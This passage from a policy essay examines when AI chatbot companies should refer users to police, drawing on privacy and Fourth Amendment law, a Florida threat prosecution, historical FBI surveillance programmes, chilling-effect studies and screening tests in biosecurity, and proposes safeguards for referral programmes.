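Van Dort notes that OpenAI broke no Canadian law by not telling the police about the future Tumbler Ridge attacker, but it could have told them. Canada's federal privacy law lets a company disclose personal information without consent in an emergency that "threatens the life, health or security of an individual". The company must then tell the user in writing without delay, which could be dangerous if the police have not yet found them. A separate provision lets a company go to the authorities on its own initiative if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the information relates to a crime that someone has committed or is about to commit. That provision does not require an emergency,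 so it suits a slow-moving plan better.

Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act goes further. A hosting service must promptly inform the police or courts of the country concerned when it becomes aware of information that makes it suspect a past, present or likely crime involving a threat to someone's life or safety. It must also give them all the relevant information it has. Van Dort describes this as a duty on large platforms, but it covers hosting services of every size. Countries can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the Act.

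It is less clear whether a chatbot is a hosting service. The EU adopted the Act in October 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT appeared, and defined hosting as storing information that users provide, at their request. A chatbot that saves users' messages and files for later use fits this definition, even if nobody else can see them, because the definition also covers private cloud storage. The best counterargument is that people use a chatbot for its answers and the storage is incidental. A chatbot that keeps conversations probably falls under Article 18, at least for what users type, but one that deletes them at once may not.

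If that is right, OpenAI's published threshold is too high for the EU. Article 18 requires a company to report when it suspects that a serious crime is "likely", while OpenAI reports only when a risk is both imminent and credible. Companies would need either a lower threshold in the EU than in the United States or one lower threshold for everyone.

The EU law still does not require companies to monitor what users store, and Article 8 forbids governments to impose a general duty to do so. In *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI*, Geist, a law professor in Ottawa, explains that Canada's Online Harms Act, which lapsed in 2025, had similar limits. It exempted private messages and did not require companies to search for harmful content, apart from a narrow exception for the sexual abuse of children. Geist warned that extending the Act to chatbots would remove these safeguards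 and turn companies into agents of the police. In the United States, prosecutors could lose evidence if companies became agents of the police.

### How a duty to scan could spoil the evidence

The Fourth Amendment restricts only the government. In a 1984 case, employees of a delivery company opened a damaged parcel, found white powder and called federal agents. The Supreme Court held that, without a warrant, the agents could look again at what the employees had already seen but could not go much further.

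The law is different if the government is behind the search. In 1989 the Court considered federal rules on drug and alcohol tests for railway workers. Some of the rules allowed railway companies to test workers but did not require it. The Court still treated those tests as government searches, because officials had removed the legal obstacles and made clear that they wanted the testing done. It upheld the tests as a reasonable safety measure. But when a government search is unreasonable, a judge can exclude the resulting evidence.

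United States v. Ackerman (2016) applied this to online reports. AOL's software found that one of four images attached to an email matched a known picture of child abuse, and AOL sent the email to NCMEC without any of its staff opening it. An NCMEC analyst then opened the email and all four attachments, and alerted the police. Neil Gorsuch, then an appeals judge, wrote that NCMEC counted as part of the government because Congress had given it special law enforcement duties and powers. Its analyst had seen more than AOL had, so this was a new search that needed a warrant. Ackerman's conviction still stood because the courts later found that NCMEC had acted in good faith.

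In 2022 the federal appeals court for the western states held in United States v. Rosenow that Yahoo and Facebook were not government agents when they investigated a user. Federal law required them to report child abuse material they knew about, but they searched for their own reasons. The law also says that companies need not monitor users or search for the material, which supported the ruling. A company that knowingly fails to report can be fined up to $850,000, but a company that doesn't search may have nothing to report.

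Courts disagree about whether police may open a file without a warrant when only software has scanned it. In 2020, one appeals court let a detective open files that Google's software had matched, because the match made their contents almost certain. In 2021, another threw out evidence in United States v. Wilson because no Google employee had viewed the images before an officer did. A third agreed with Wilson in 2024 but allowed the evidence because the police had acted in good faith.

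Threats are a harder case than images because a hash match identifies a file almost perfectly, while a flag on a conversation is a guess that is usually wrong. Under either approach, an officer has a weak legal basis for opening a flagged conversation that nobody at the company has read. So a person at the company should read every message before sending it to the police, and the referral should record who read what. Most careful companies would do this anyway to avoid false alarms.

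If Congress ordered AI providers to scan every conversation for threats and report what they found, each scan could count as a government search of someone who wasn't suspected of anything. In 2001 the Supreme Court rejected a hospital's programme of testing pregnant women for cocaine and passing the results to the police, because its immediate purpose was to gather evidence for law enforcement. Prosecutors might argue that the scans serve public safety, like the railway tests, but scans whose results go straight to the police look more like the hospital's tests. Prosecutors could also argue that users have no privacy in what they tell a company, though Chatrie has weakened that argument.

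The first few convictions might survive, because courts usually accept evidence that officers gathered by relying in good faith on a law that no court had yet struck down. Excluding evidence affects only the trial, so the police could still stop an attack, but the attacker might go free. Convictions that begin with a company's voluntary scan do not carry this risk, so a law meant to catch more people planning attacks could make them harder to punish.

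Officials can cause the same problem without passing a law. An FBI agent who gives an AI company a general list of warning signs is doing what Tripwire agents do in shops. An agent who asks it to search for certain phrases, or to monitor a particular user, is asking for a search and should get a warrant. The agent's feedback should therefore be about reports the company has already sent.

### How a private chat became a crime

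A referral usually gives the police a clue to a crime, but in the case of the Florida woman who allegedly told Claude that she would attack a sheriff's office, the messages themselves are the alleged crime.

The Florida law, published by the Florida Senate as *Written or electronic threats to kill, do bodily injury* (2024), makes it a felony to send, post or transmit a written threat to kill or injure someone or to carry out a mass shooting "in any manner in which it may be viewed by another person". Dellinger gives the maximum penalty as 15 years in prison and a $10,000 fine.

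Claude is not a person, so prosecutors need a human reader. The obvious candidates are the members of Anthropic's review team, who read the messages before they told the police. The statute may not require even that, because on a literal reading it is enough that company staff could have read the messages. The same words would be legal in a paper diary or typed into a model running on the woman's own laptop. Anthropic set up its review team to find dangerous people, but the team's existence may also make a threat in a private chat a felony.

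Florida's Third District Court of Appeal interpreted a slightly earlier version of the law broadly, noting that posting a threat on social media was enough, whoever it was aimed at. But people post on social media for others to read, while most chatbot users expect no audience. The local police have also used the law freely. McArthur (2022), a reporter at a Florida television station, found that they had arrested at least two dozen children under it in the same county since the start of 2020, including one at the end of fifth grade.

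The woman's best defence may be the First Amendment, which protects free speech but not "true threats". According to AEI, the Supreme Court has defined these as statements in which the speaker "means to communicate" a serious intent to commit violence. Since its Counterman ruling in 2023, prosecutors must also show that the speaker consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would see the words as threatening violence (Birnholtz and Kugler, *True Threats, Public Safety, and Free Speech*, 2026). Someone who thought of Claude as a diary may not have imagined that anyone would read the messages. But one of her alleged messages began "This is 100% last chance", which sounds like a warning, even if only to Claude.

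After the arrest, the sheriff said that AI users are "never truly anonymous". As more people learn this, it will be harder for future defendants to argue that they expected privacy.

The court appointed a public defender for the woman and set her first formal hearing on the charge for 2 November (Constantin, *‘You are never truly anonymous’*, 2026). A plea deal would leave the question about chatbots unanswered. The man whom OpenAI reported for planning to kill his ex-girlfriend took a plea deal on 13 August. He pleaded guilty to three felonies, including making written threats to kill, and received eight years' probation, with no prison time and no felony conviction on his record (IT之家, *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了*, 2026).

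The case against him could stand without what he had told ChatGPT. He had also pestered his ex-girlfriend by phone, text and social media, switching to numbers generated by apps, and she had kept screenshots of his threats. The referral still mattered because it brought the police to her door to check that she was safe. They found her frightened. She had ended the relationship by phone because she was too afraid to do it in person. A referral like this is the strongest kind because the police can check it against evidence from outside the chat.

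Companies should require slightly stronger evidence before referring a user to the police where laws like Florida's apply. A private remark there can lead to a 15-year sentence, so a mistaken referral can do far more harm than the weeks in jail assumed in the earlier calculation. They should also tell the police whether they have any sign that the user showed the messages to anyone else.

### A duty to report and a demand for warrants

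Van Dort wants Congress to copy the child abuse law for other serious threats. When a company's software flags a threat, the company would have to send it to a tipline, and independent experts would decide whether the police should see it. She argues that this would free companies from a decision they are badly placed to make and put trained people in charge of borderline cases.

Using experts is a good idea, but the plan as Van Dort describes it has two weaknesses. A duty to send in whatever the software flags would overwhelm the experts, since a hypothetical provider with a billion users would have about a million false flags. And a tipline with legal powers like NCMEC's would probably count as part of the government under Ackerman, so its experts would need a warrant to read anything that no one at the company had already read. Congress could fix both problems by requiring companies to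 report only threats that their own reviewers have read and judged serious, though that would return much of the decision to the companies.

Privacy advocates, by contrast, want to make it harder for the government to obtain chat logs. *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026) is a model law written for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, a children's advocacy group. It would bar any government body from compelling a chatbot company to hand over conversations without a wiretap warrant. To get one under federal law, investigators must normally show that ordinary methods have failed, are unlikely to work or would be too dangerous. That is a high standard for stored messages, but chat logs can be as intimate as phone calls.

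The bill limits only what governments may compel, although its summary says it would stop companies from giving the police access to chats without a proper warrant. A company could still refer a user on its own initiative, as Anthropic did in Florida. A state that passed the bill could restrict its own police but probably not the FBI.

The bill may also restrict threat detection by accident. It bans companies from profiling users' personality and behaviour beyond what they need to answer a request, except for "user safety". That exception would clearly cover a system that looks for users who may hurt themselves, but it might not cover one that looks for users who may hurt somebody else. If the drafters want to allow both, adding "or the safety of others" to the exception would be enough.

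Legislators could adopt both a duty to report, which governs what companies send, and the warrant rule, which governs what the police may demand. A company could then report a narrow threat quickly, and the police would need to persuade a judge before reading the rest.

### The risks of reporting and of staying silent

In the United States, a company that reports the wrong person faces fairly little legal risk. Users can sue over a disclosure that breaks the Stored Communications Act and recover at least $1,000 if they win, but good faith is a defence. A user could also sue for defamation. California protects most people who report a crime to the police from such suits, but since 2021 it has not protected those who knowingly or recklessly make a false report. A company whose reviewers read the conversation and wrote down their reasons for reporting it should be safe in nearly every case.

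Staying silent is becoming riskier for companies. OpenAI faces the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, and Florida's attorney general has announced a criminal investigation of the company connected with the shooting at Florida State University (*Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*). The model bill would go further and hold chatbot companies liable for injuries their products cause users, even if the companies had taken all reasonable care. But the liability clause mentions only users, so it might not help the families of people shot by a user.

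Companies will conclude, as the banks did, that they should report when in doubt. Van Dort hopes a clear legal duty would reduce the pressure, but banks have had such a duty for decades, and it made them file more reports. Courts could instead protect any company that had published its threshold and recorded its reasons, whether or not it had called the police. Geist's preferred law would make companies disclose their safety policies and show how they enforce them, which would give courts much of what they need to apply such a rule.

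The drawback is that a company could follow a bad procedure perfectly. OpenAI had both a threshold and reviewers in June 2025, so a court would still have to decide whether the threshold was reasonable.

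## Keeping the programme from becoming surveillance

The FBI once asked librarians for much the same help that it now asks of chemical suppliers. From the 1960s its agents visited scientific and technical libraries, mostly around New York, and asked the staff about readers who might be collecting information for the Soviet Union. Soviet officials did use American technical libraries, but the visits, which the FBI called the Library Awareness Program, turned librarians into some of the bureau's most determined opponents.

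### Readers with foreign names

James Geer, who ran the FBI's Intelligence Division, told Congress in July 1988 that the aim was to make librarians notice odd events. His example, which College & Research Libraries News' *Washington Hotline* recounts, was an agricultural attaché who wanted to read about a form of energy used in radar. That request is a good warning sign because, like Aldawsari's order, it didn't fit the person's story.

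In the libraries, FBI agents apparently made much cruder requests. According to the Los Angeles Times' *FBI Checked on Critics of Its Library Probes*, they contacted at least 21 libraries and asked staff to report "suspicious" users or those with foreign-sounding names. NCJRS (1991), the US Justice Department's research library, summarises a book that found agents asked for confidential information about readers solely because of their nationality. In a university science library, that test flags every foreign student, even if only one reader is a spy.

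The FBI said the programme covered only the New York area. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reported testimony that 18 libraries had described being approached and that the programme was more widespread than the FBI had acknowledged. The FBI answered that its visits elsewhere followed specific leads, but librarians gave examples of general questions about what foreigners read, and nobody outside the bureau could check the FBI's account.

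After librarians and civil libertarians made the programme public in 1987, the FBI ran checks on 266 people, including critics of the programme, to find out whether a Soviet campaign lay behind the criticism. A spokesman called the checks minimal and denied any large effort to discredit the critics. The American Library Association condemned the programme in July 1988. By then, 38 states protected library records from anyone without a court order or subpoena. The FBI had relied on librarians' goodwill for the occasional useful tip, and lost it by asking for too much.

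In 2004, a small library system in Washington state showed how firmly librarians now held this position. According to its director, Airoldi, an FBI agent asked for the names of everyone who had borrowed a biography of Osama bin Laden. A reader had found a margin note whose writer seemed to confess to being a criminal and called hostility toward America a religious duty. The library refused to give names without legal process. The FBI returned with a grand jury subpoena, then withdrew it when the library decided to contest it.

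The note closely matched something bin Laden had told an interviewer in 1998, so whoever wrote it may only have been copying a quotation. Reviewers at an AI company will face this problem constantly, because people paste other people's words into chatbots.

### An artist's petri dishes

In May 2004 Steve Kurtz, an art professor in Buffalo, New York, called the emergency services because his wife had died of heart failure. The police who came noticed petri dishes and laboratory equipment and reported them. Kurtz explained that they were for his art, which dealt with genetically modified food and germ warfare. According to *Exhibit showcases Buffalo artist's legal battle* (Thompson, 2008), the Joint Terrorism Task Force then sent dozens of agents, some in protective suits, while television cameras filmed. Kurtz could not go home for eight days, and the authorities seized his car and temporarily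 froze his bank accounts.

The officers' report was reasonable, because someone who finds bacteria growing in the home of a woman who has just died should tell somebody. The state's health authorities then concluded that nothing in the house endangered the public, and the matter could have ended there.

Instead the investigation spread. Miller's *Bioterror art case ongoing* reports that the FBI questioned two geneticists and that investigators subpoenaed a former student of Kurtz and the publisher of his books. A grand jury declined to charge Kurtz with bioterrorism but indicted him for mail and wire fraud over $256 worth of bacteria that a geneticist, Robert Ferrell, had obtained for him. Prosecutors said the case concerned the improper transfer of controlled bacteria and had nothing to do with Kurtz's work or ideology. Kurtz thought the agents had embarrassed themselves and needed a result.

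In April 2008 a judge dismissed the indictment as "insufficient on its face". Ferrell, who had cancer and had suffered several strokes, had already pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour. Whoever is right about the motives, the original suspicion had collapsed within about a week, yet the case went on for four years. A referral from an AI company could go the same way. The police might find that a threat came from a novel, then notice that the same conversation mentions the user's drug habit or unpaid taxes.

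### The FBI tries again with biologists

Kurtz's case alarmed amateur biologists, whose help the FBI would soon want. In the late 2000s they began to set up community laboratories, whose members often distrusted the authorities. Edward You, an FBI agent who had trained as a biochemist, set out to win them over. In 2009 he organised a conference in San Francisco that introduced amateurs, academics and company scientists to their local FBI agents, as he recalls in *Edward You Protected America From Bioterror* in Issues in Science and Technology.

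Edward You told the Combating Terrorism Center, a research centre at the US Military Academy, that he wanted the amateurs to run a "neighborhood watch". They would know better than any agent what looked odd in a laboratory. The amateurs also wrote codes of ethics, which he says he influenced only indirectly. His approach was much better than the library programme because agents introduced themselves openly and asked about behaviour instead of names.

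When asked whether the laboratories had produced any leads, You said there had been "no identified threats". This could mean that amateur biologists are harmless or that the monitoring misses threats. Scientists also helped by telling the FBI where the technology was heading. A student group, for example, warned that engineered microbes might one day make illegal drugs. You was describing his own programme, but his account is more believable because he claimed few, if any, arrests for it.

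Some observers were wary. In *DIYbio and the "New FBI"*, Scroggins writes that agents at a 2012 meeting in California kept telling the amateurs that they worked for the "new FBI", not the "old FBI". In *Collaborating on biotech policy*, from Stanford's CISAC, the researcher Megan Palmer says the real test will be a "triggering event", such as a suspected attack, or the FBI prying too far into biologists' lives.

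Goodwill doesn't transfer easily from one police force to another, either. Foreign amateurs who attended a later FBI meeting introduced themselves to their own police afterwards. According to You, the reply was roughly "who the hell are you?" An AI company that sets up police contacts in 20 countries should expect reactions to the same referral to vary from country to country.

### A partnership that few outsiders could see

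InfraGard, the FBI's partnership with private companies, began to fight computer crime and later expanded to cover all threats to critical infrastructure. In *The Surveillance-Industrial Complex*, a report for the American Civil Liberties Union, Stanley (2004) counted more than 10,000 members and complained that the list of companies was secret. Several members had told a newspaper that they had received a list of websites terrorists visited and were monitoring their own networks for anyone who viewed those sites. Stanley feared that companies with millions of customers were becoming "surrogate eyes and ears for the FBI".

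Some criticism went well beyond the evidence. Technology Liberation Front's *Is InfraGard a Privacy Threat?* (2008) examined another critic's attack and found no proof that members were passing on customers' private information. The same year The Progressive, a left-wing magazine, reported an anonymous member's claim that officials had given members permission to "shoot to kill" under martial law. The FBI called the story's claims "patently false" and said members had no more right to use force than other civilians. The magazine stood by the story and said a second member, whom it had named, had confirmed discussions of lethal force. Publishing the membership list and meeting agendas would have settled much of this.

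Secrecy didn't protect the members either. In December 2022 a hacker offered contact details for more than 80,000 of them for sale. Krebs on Security (2022) reported that the hacker was also messaging members from an FBI-vetted account in the name of a financial company's chief executive. Fortune (2022) reported that the database had fields for Social Security numbers and dates of birth, but cautious members had left them blank. A stolen list of users flagged by an AI company would do much more damage, because it would link people's names to alarming things they had typed.

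### Bank records after the Capitol riot

A more recent dispute concerns what banks gave the FBI after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. The main accounts come from the Republican majority on the House Judiciary Committee, so they are one party's version. The committee's *Financial Surveillance in the United States* (2024) accused federal agencies of prying into Americans' private transactions. According to a summary by the law firm Orrick, *House Committee report finds broad financial surveillance by federal government* (2024), the committee's March report said that banks had provided data with no link to a crime, particularly about people with conservative views.

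*The Banking Surveillance Industrial Complex*, a commentary from the libertarian think tank Independent Institute, quotes an FBI email to Bank of America. The bureau wanted information on customers who had made transactions in the Washington area and had also made "ANY historical purchase" of a firearm, or had booked a room or a flight within certain dates. FinCEN also gave banks search terms for finding people involved in political violence. National Review reported that these included "MAGA" and "Trump", but also "Biden" and "Pelosi".

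In December 2024 the House Judiciary Committee argued in a second report that agents were using suspicious activity reports to avoid legal process. An agent could mention a customer to a bank, the bank could file a report, and the agent could then read it without a subpoena.

Bank of America said that banks must cooperate with law enforcement inquiries and that it had done so within the law. Democrats on the committee rejected the wider claim that the agencies had been turned against conservatives. The search terms slightly support the Democrats, since terms that include Biden and Pelosi could be meant to find threats against the two politicians. The investigators were looking for people who had just attacked Congress, and by the committee's own account, an FBI official had the Bank of America list removed from the bureau's systems because it contained no allegation of a crime.

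But the complaint isn't only partisan. *Public/private partnerships for financial surveillance*, by the civil liberties project Papers, Please!, called the committee's description of cooperation between banks and government accurate. The House Judiciary Committee (2025) was still pressing the FBI about it after Republicans took the White House. Even read charitably, the firearms request was a bad one, because buying a gun is usually legal and so is spending money in Washington. An AI company could receive the same kind of request, for everyone in a city who had ever asked about guns, and should refuse it unless it comes with a warrant.

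The bank requests at least concerned one event. Operation Shamrock, which Stanley also describes, had no such limit. In 1945 the big American telegraph companies agreed to give the government copies of all messages entering or leaving the country, although their own lawyers advised against it. The agreement gave the government much more power once the companies computerised in the 1960s, because the National Security Agency could then search each day's traffic for keywords. The agency began to look for anti-war and civil rights protesters, and even Quakers.

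### Is a chat an order or a diary?

These cases suggest that the chemical supplier is the wrong model for most of what an AI company sees. Osman (2026) writes in *The push to regulate chatbots after Tumbler Ridge is raising privacy fears* that people treat chatbots as private, like a diary or a friend. Geist finds it hard to see any difference between a chatbot prompt and a search query, a text message or an email. A library record similarly shows what somebody wondered about. Most people never act on what they looked up, and those who do usually act much later.

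The best objection to comparing chatbot conversations with diaries or library records is that a chatbot writes something new for one reader's purpose. In several of the cases in Anthropic's report, Claude did part of the work by drafting grant applications or emails to suppliers. A person who gets a chatbot to write software for a theft has taken a step in the theft, just as Aldawsari took a step in his plot when he placed his order.

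Each comparison fits different conversations. To tell which one applies, it helps to ask what the user would have lost if the chatbot had never replied. The answer is a listener for a man who typed that he hated his brother, and a tool for a man who wanted a plan for getting into his brother's house unseen.

When the user wants a tool, the company is a supplier and can refuse or check the customer on fairly slight suspicion, since neither step gives the police any information. When the user is thinking aloud, the company is closer to a librarian who has been handed a diary, and it should go to the police only if somebody's life or safety is in serious danger. Many conversations will be mixed, like that of the invented man in Portugal, who was mostly venting but also asked when the night shift started.

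Taylor Owen of McGill University told Osman that the companies already monitor conversations, which weakens the diary comparison in practice. Users can't go back to conversations that nobody reads, but they can still demand limits on what happens after a reviewer has read them.

### What people stop reading and asking

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, revealed how much internet traffic the agency was collecting. His disclosures let researchers measure what people do when they learn they may be watched.

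In a study published in 2016, the legal scholar Jonathon Penney compared monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after the disclosures, over a total of 32 months. Views fell by 20% to 30%, depending on the measure, and a rising trend turned into a falling one. Groups of less sensitive articles showed no similar change. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may have raised interest shortly before the disclosures, which would exaggerate the fall, but it would not easily explain why the decline lasted.

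Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker asked people to rate 282 search terms by how likely each was to get someone into trouble, then compared Google search volumes in 11 countries before and after June 2013. Searches for the terms rated most likely to cause trouble with the US government fell by about two points on Google's 100-point index, which is a small effect. But outside the United States, searches on personally sensitive subjects fell too, although intelligence agencies were unlikely to be interested in them.

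Surveys from the time found larger changes, as surveys often do. In a 2013 survey of 520 American writers by the writers' group PEN America, 16% said they had avoided writing or speaking about a subject because of surveillance. That figure is likely too high, because writers who worry about surveillance were probably keener to respond. In 2015, a quarter of Americans who had heard of the programmes told the Pew Research Center that they had changed how they used phones or the internet at least somewhat.

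There is less evidence about chatbot users. In a 2025 study, Jabari Kwesi and colleagues interviewed 21 Americans who had used general chatbots for mental health. Some wrongly believed that the privacy rules for doctors and therapists covered their conversations. People who believe this have little reason to hold back, so they may become less frank only once they hear about arrests like the one in Florida. A study like Penney's could test this if a company released weekly counts of conversations on sensitive subjects from before and after a well-publicised referral.

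People in a crisis may lose the most from surveillance. Matt Blanchard and Barry Farber, psychologists at Columbia University, asked 66 therapy patients why they had hidden suicidal thoughts from their therapist. About 70% said they feared being put in hospital against their will. Someone who thinks a chatbot will send the police may hide such thoughts from it too, and never see the crisis line it would have offered. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was not referring cases of self-harm to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. That was a sensible default, but users can rely on it only if the chatbot explains it when the subject comes up.

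Other users will switch to an open-weight model that runs on their own computer. Someone carefully planning harm has the strongest reason to do this, but a novelist or a patient who doesn't want their conversations read also has reason to switch. None of them will then get a referral or, in many cases, the built-in help that a large company offers.

### Counting the cost to everyone else

The earlier calculation about reporting thresholds counted only the harm to a person whom the company reports by mistake. It left out everyone who becomes more guarded. In the same invented units, a mistaken referral does 1 unit of harm and a killing does 1,000. If the company refers 720 people who would each kill someone, and the police stop one in ten, they prevent 72 killings, or 72,000 units of harm.

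Suppose that 1% of the company's billion users stop asking about something that matters to them, and that this harms each of them a hundredth as much as a mistaken referral would. The total harm equals that of 100,000 mistaken referrals, which outweighs the programme's benefit. If only 0.1% of users hold back, the total falls to 10,000 and the programme is clearly worthwhile. The number of referrals is the same in both cases, but in the first more users believe the company is watching. A company can influence that belief by keeping the programme narrow and proving that it is.

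Osman cites no poll on whether Canadians want AI companies to call the police. In a survey for the federal privacy commissioner a year before her article, 89% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about their privacy. Only 40% believed that businesses respected their privacy rights, while 62% believed the government did. A Leger poll in August 2025 found that 83% were worried about privacy and AI.

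Those numbers don't show that Canadians would oppose referrals. They might well support a call to police about a planned school shooting while objecting to strangers reading their conversations, though a company can't make such calls without having people read some conversations. A useful poll would describe the whole arrangement, including how many innocent people's chats reviewers read for each real threat. The gap between 40% and 62% suggests that people might accept referrals more readily if somebody outside the company oversaw them.

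### When the list is every crime

China already requires AI companies to report users who use their services for illegal activities. Under interim rules that took effect in August 2023, a generative AI provider that finds such a user must warn them, restrict their account or cut them off, keep the records, and report to the authorities. Separate rules on synthetic media require providers to verify users' real identities.

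On paper, China's requirement that chatbot companies report illegal use is similar to what some Western politicians have asked for. The trouble is that the same rules forbid content that incites people to overturn the socialist system or harms the country's image. In 2009 a Beijing court sentenced the writer Liu Xiaobo, who later won the Nobel Peace Prize, to 11 years in prison for inciting subversion, mainly because of his essays and a petition for democratic reform. If a writer drafted such a petition with a Chinese chatbot today, that use would be illegal and the company would have to report it.

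A duty to report "illegal use" therefore grows whenever a government makes something else illegal, even if the reporting rule stays the same. This matters in democracies too, as Florida's law on written threats shows. Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act is much safer because it covers only crimes that threaten someone's life or safety. An American company with users in many countries should choose harms that it would report anywhere, rather than promise to enforce each country's criminal law.

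### Safeguards and the failures they answer

| Safeguard | What the company does | The failure it answers |
|---|---|---|
| A closed list of harms | Refers users only for serious violence against others, weapons of mass destruction and the sexual abuse of children | InfraGard spread from computer crime to every threat, and a bioterrorism scare about Kurtz became a fraud case |
| A human decision | Has a trained person read the messages and sign the referral | A margin note that was probably a quotation led the FBI to ask for a list of readers |
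| Minimum data | Sends only what bears on the threat and deletes it on a set date | A thief stole InfraGard's member database |
| Notice and appeal | Tells the user once it is safe, and passes on their explanation | Library readers and bank customers could not answer suspicions they never heard about |
| No standing police access | Sends single cases and requires a data request for anything else | Operation Shamrock gave the government every telegram, and the FBI asked a bank for customers by description |
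| Published counts | Reports how many accounts staff read and how many people it referred, by country and type of harm | The FBI said that its library programme stayed in New York, and librarians disagreed |
| An outside reviewer | Opens its files, including dismissed cases, to someone independent | The public had to choose between the FBI's word and its critics' word |

The closed list will be the hardest safeguard to maintain. Ann Cavoukian, a former privacy commissioner of Ontario, told Osman that after a tragedy like Tumbler Ridge there is always a reason why access to people's data matters more than their privacy. A company could deliberately slow additions to the list by announcing each one three months ahead and applying it only to later conversations. The rule will feel wrong when reviewers sometimes find something terrible that isn't on the list, such as a user stealing from an elderly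 parent, but making an exception for each such case would soon leave the company with no list.

Even a strict list doesn't limit what the police do with a referral. If a referral about a shooting also reveals a drug offence, American police can generally use that information too, as long as they received it lawfully. Only a law could stop that completely, so the company can best protect the user by sending less.

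Deletion matters for the same reason. The Los Angeles Times also reported on an FBI investigation, from 1983 to 1985, of Americans who opposed US policy in El Salvador. The FBI's director later conceded that the bureau had overstepped, and six agents faced discipline. The files named thousands of innocent people. The FBI agreed to move the files to the National Archives, which a congressman said would keep them from harming someone in a later background check.

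A suspect who receives notice may run or destroy evidence. Banks avoid this by never telling the customer, which protects the investigation but is unfair to customers who did nothing wrong. It would be better for the company to tell the user after six months, unless a judge agreed to a longer delay.

An appeal also needs a specific decision to challenge. Pavlidis and colleagues point out that people could once contest suspicion because it came from a particular decision, while modern banking software keeps updating its scores, which may not be explainable. A signed referral with written reasons gives the user a decision to contest, so the human reviewer and the appeal depend on each other. If the user's explanation is convincing, the company should send it to every police force that received the referral.

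If the company refuses the police standing access, they will not find the cases it misses. Some officers will reasonably object, because a search portal might occasionally save a life. But a portal would also let any agent read the private conversations of anyone who had used the chatbot, and in the United States it could make the company's own searches look like government searches. An urgent phone call gives the police most of a portal's speed without these risks.

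The outside reviewer could be a judge or privacy commissioner, but should not be a police force or a political committee. Michelle Rempel Garner, a Conservative member of Canada's parliament, has proposed that a judge should decide whether personal information can be accessed. That would be too slow when someone threatens to shoot people on Friday, but the reviewer could examine a sample of referrals afterwards and publish the findings. Librarians and a private research group needed a lawsuit and about two years to get 1,200 documents from the FBI. A reviewer with access to the same files could have found out within days whether the FBI's programme had stayed in New York.

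## Testing whether the programme works

An outside reviewer can find out whether a company followed its own rules, but it is much harder to find out whether following them prevents any attacks. The older programmes never established this, and the National Academies committee found little evidence on whether American chemical controls prevent attacks.

### Why nobody knows

The committee suggested two reasons: reductions in risk are hard to measure, and few people had checked what the schemes achieved. Trade figures don't help, because a bomb maker needs so little of a chemical compared with what industry ships that a plot would never show up in the totals.

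The programmes' successes are also mostly invisible. Someone who leaves a shop because the clerk asked a question looks like any customer who changed his mind, and there is no record of someone who was too afraid to go in.

Attacks are too rare to show whether the programme works. American authorities recorded 381 bombing-related incidents in 2021, according to HSToday. If Operation Flashpoint, the campaign to alert shops to bomb makers, prevented one in ten, there would be 38 fewer incidents a year, a superb result for leaflets and shop visits. But if incidents happen at random around a steady average, chance alone produces a difference that large between two years about one time in six. The causes of bombings also change from year to year, which makes the effect even harder to see.

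So agencies count what they did. Flashpoint's team made more than 8,000 outreach efforts, and a 2022 campaign by post and email reached 700,000 businesses. That is nearly three times the estimated 250,000 businesses that handle these materials, so either the mailing list was far too broad or the estimate is far too low. Neither count shows whether shop workers remember the advice, but agencies could find out with a few hundred phone calls.

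A randomised trial, as used in medicine, won't work for police referrals. Suppose that 1% of the borderline users an AI company considers reporting would go on to attack someone, and that a referral halves the risk. To detect that effect reliably, researchers would need about 9,400 such users, half of them chosen by lottery to be reported. At OpenAI's rate of about 200 referrals a quarter, the trial would take nearly 12 years, and nobody would accept a lottery over whether to warn the police.

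### Pretending to be the dangerous customer

The best evidence comes from tests in which people posed as the customers a programme was supposed to stop. These tests can show whether the programme would detect an attack, but not how many attacks it prevents.

Esvelt (2024), an MIT biologist, described the best-known test in testimony to a Senate committee. With the FBI's approval, his team ordered DNA fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed more than 50 million people, from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them. Esvelt's *It shouldn’t be easy to buy synthetic DNA fragments* notes that the suppliers included companies that check their customers' orders. The team had disguised the orders slightly, as a criminal might. The University of Nebraska Medical Center reports that the researchers also obtained the genetic material for ricin, a poison, and concluded that nearly all the screening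 practices in use in October 2023 had failed.

The industry consortium's estimated 80% share of the world's capacity measures who has joined, but this test measured what suppliers caught.

The buyers were experts who understood how screening works, so the result shows what a capable person could have done, not how an ordinary criminal would have fared. The test also covered the whole process at once, so it doesn't show which step failed when a supplier shipped a bad order. The software may have missed the sequence, or an employee may have accepted a weak explanation after the software flagged it, and these faults need different fixes.

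EBRC's *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* describes a test that could separate the effects of customer checks and sequence checks. EBRC, a consortium of engineering biologists, planned to test suppliers in 2024 and 2025 with several kinds of customer and sequences of varying risk. If a supplier refuses a doubtful customer but sells the same sequence to a plausible one, it is relying on the customer check. If it questions a plausible customer about a harmless gene, it is wasting its own time and the customer's, which a test made up only of dangerous orders would not reveal.

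Screening software can also go out of date. In 2025 Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues, mostly at Microsoft, reported in *Science* that they had used AI tools to design tens of thousands of variants of 72 dangerous proteins. They made none of the proteins, but ran the matching DNA sequences through four screening programs, one of which missed more than three-quarters of them. The team told the developers before publishing, and after repairs the programs caught on average about 97% of the variants judged most likely to work.

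A test should end this way. The testers found a weakness, the people who could fix it learned of it first, and a second round of the same test measured how much the fix helped. The remaining 3% still matter, and "most likely to work" is a prediction that nobody has checked in a laboratory.

### Three tests of the same regulator

GAO has tested the controls on radioactive material three times in 15 years. Hospitals use this material to treat cancer, but someone could also put it in a "dirty bomb", which scatters it with ordinary explosives. Buyers need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) or from a state that issues licences under an agreement with the NRC.

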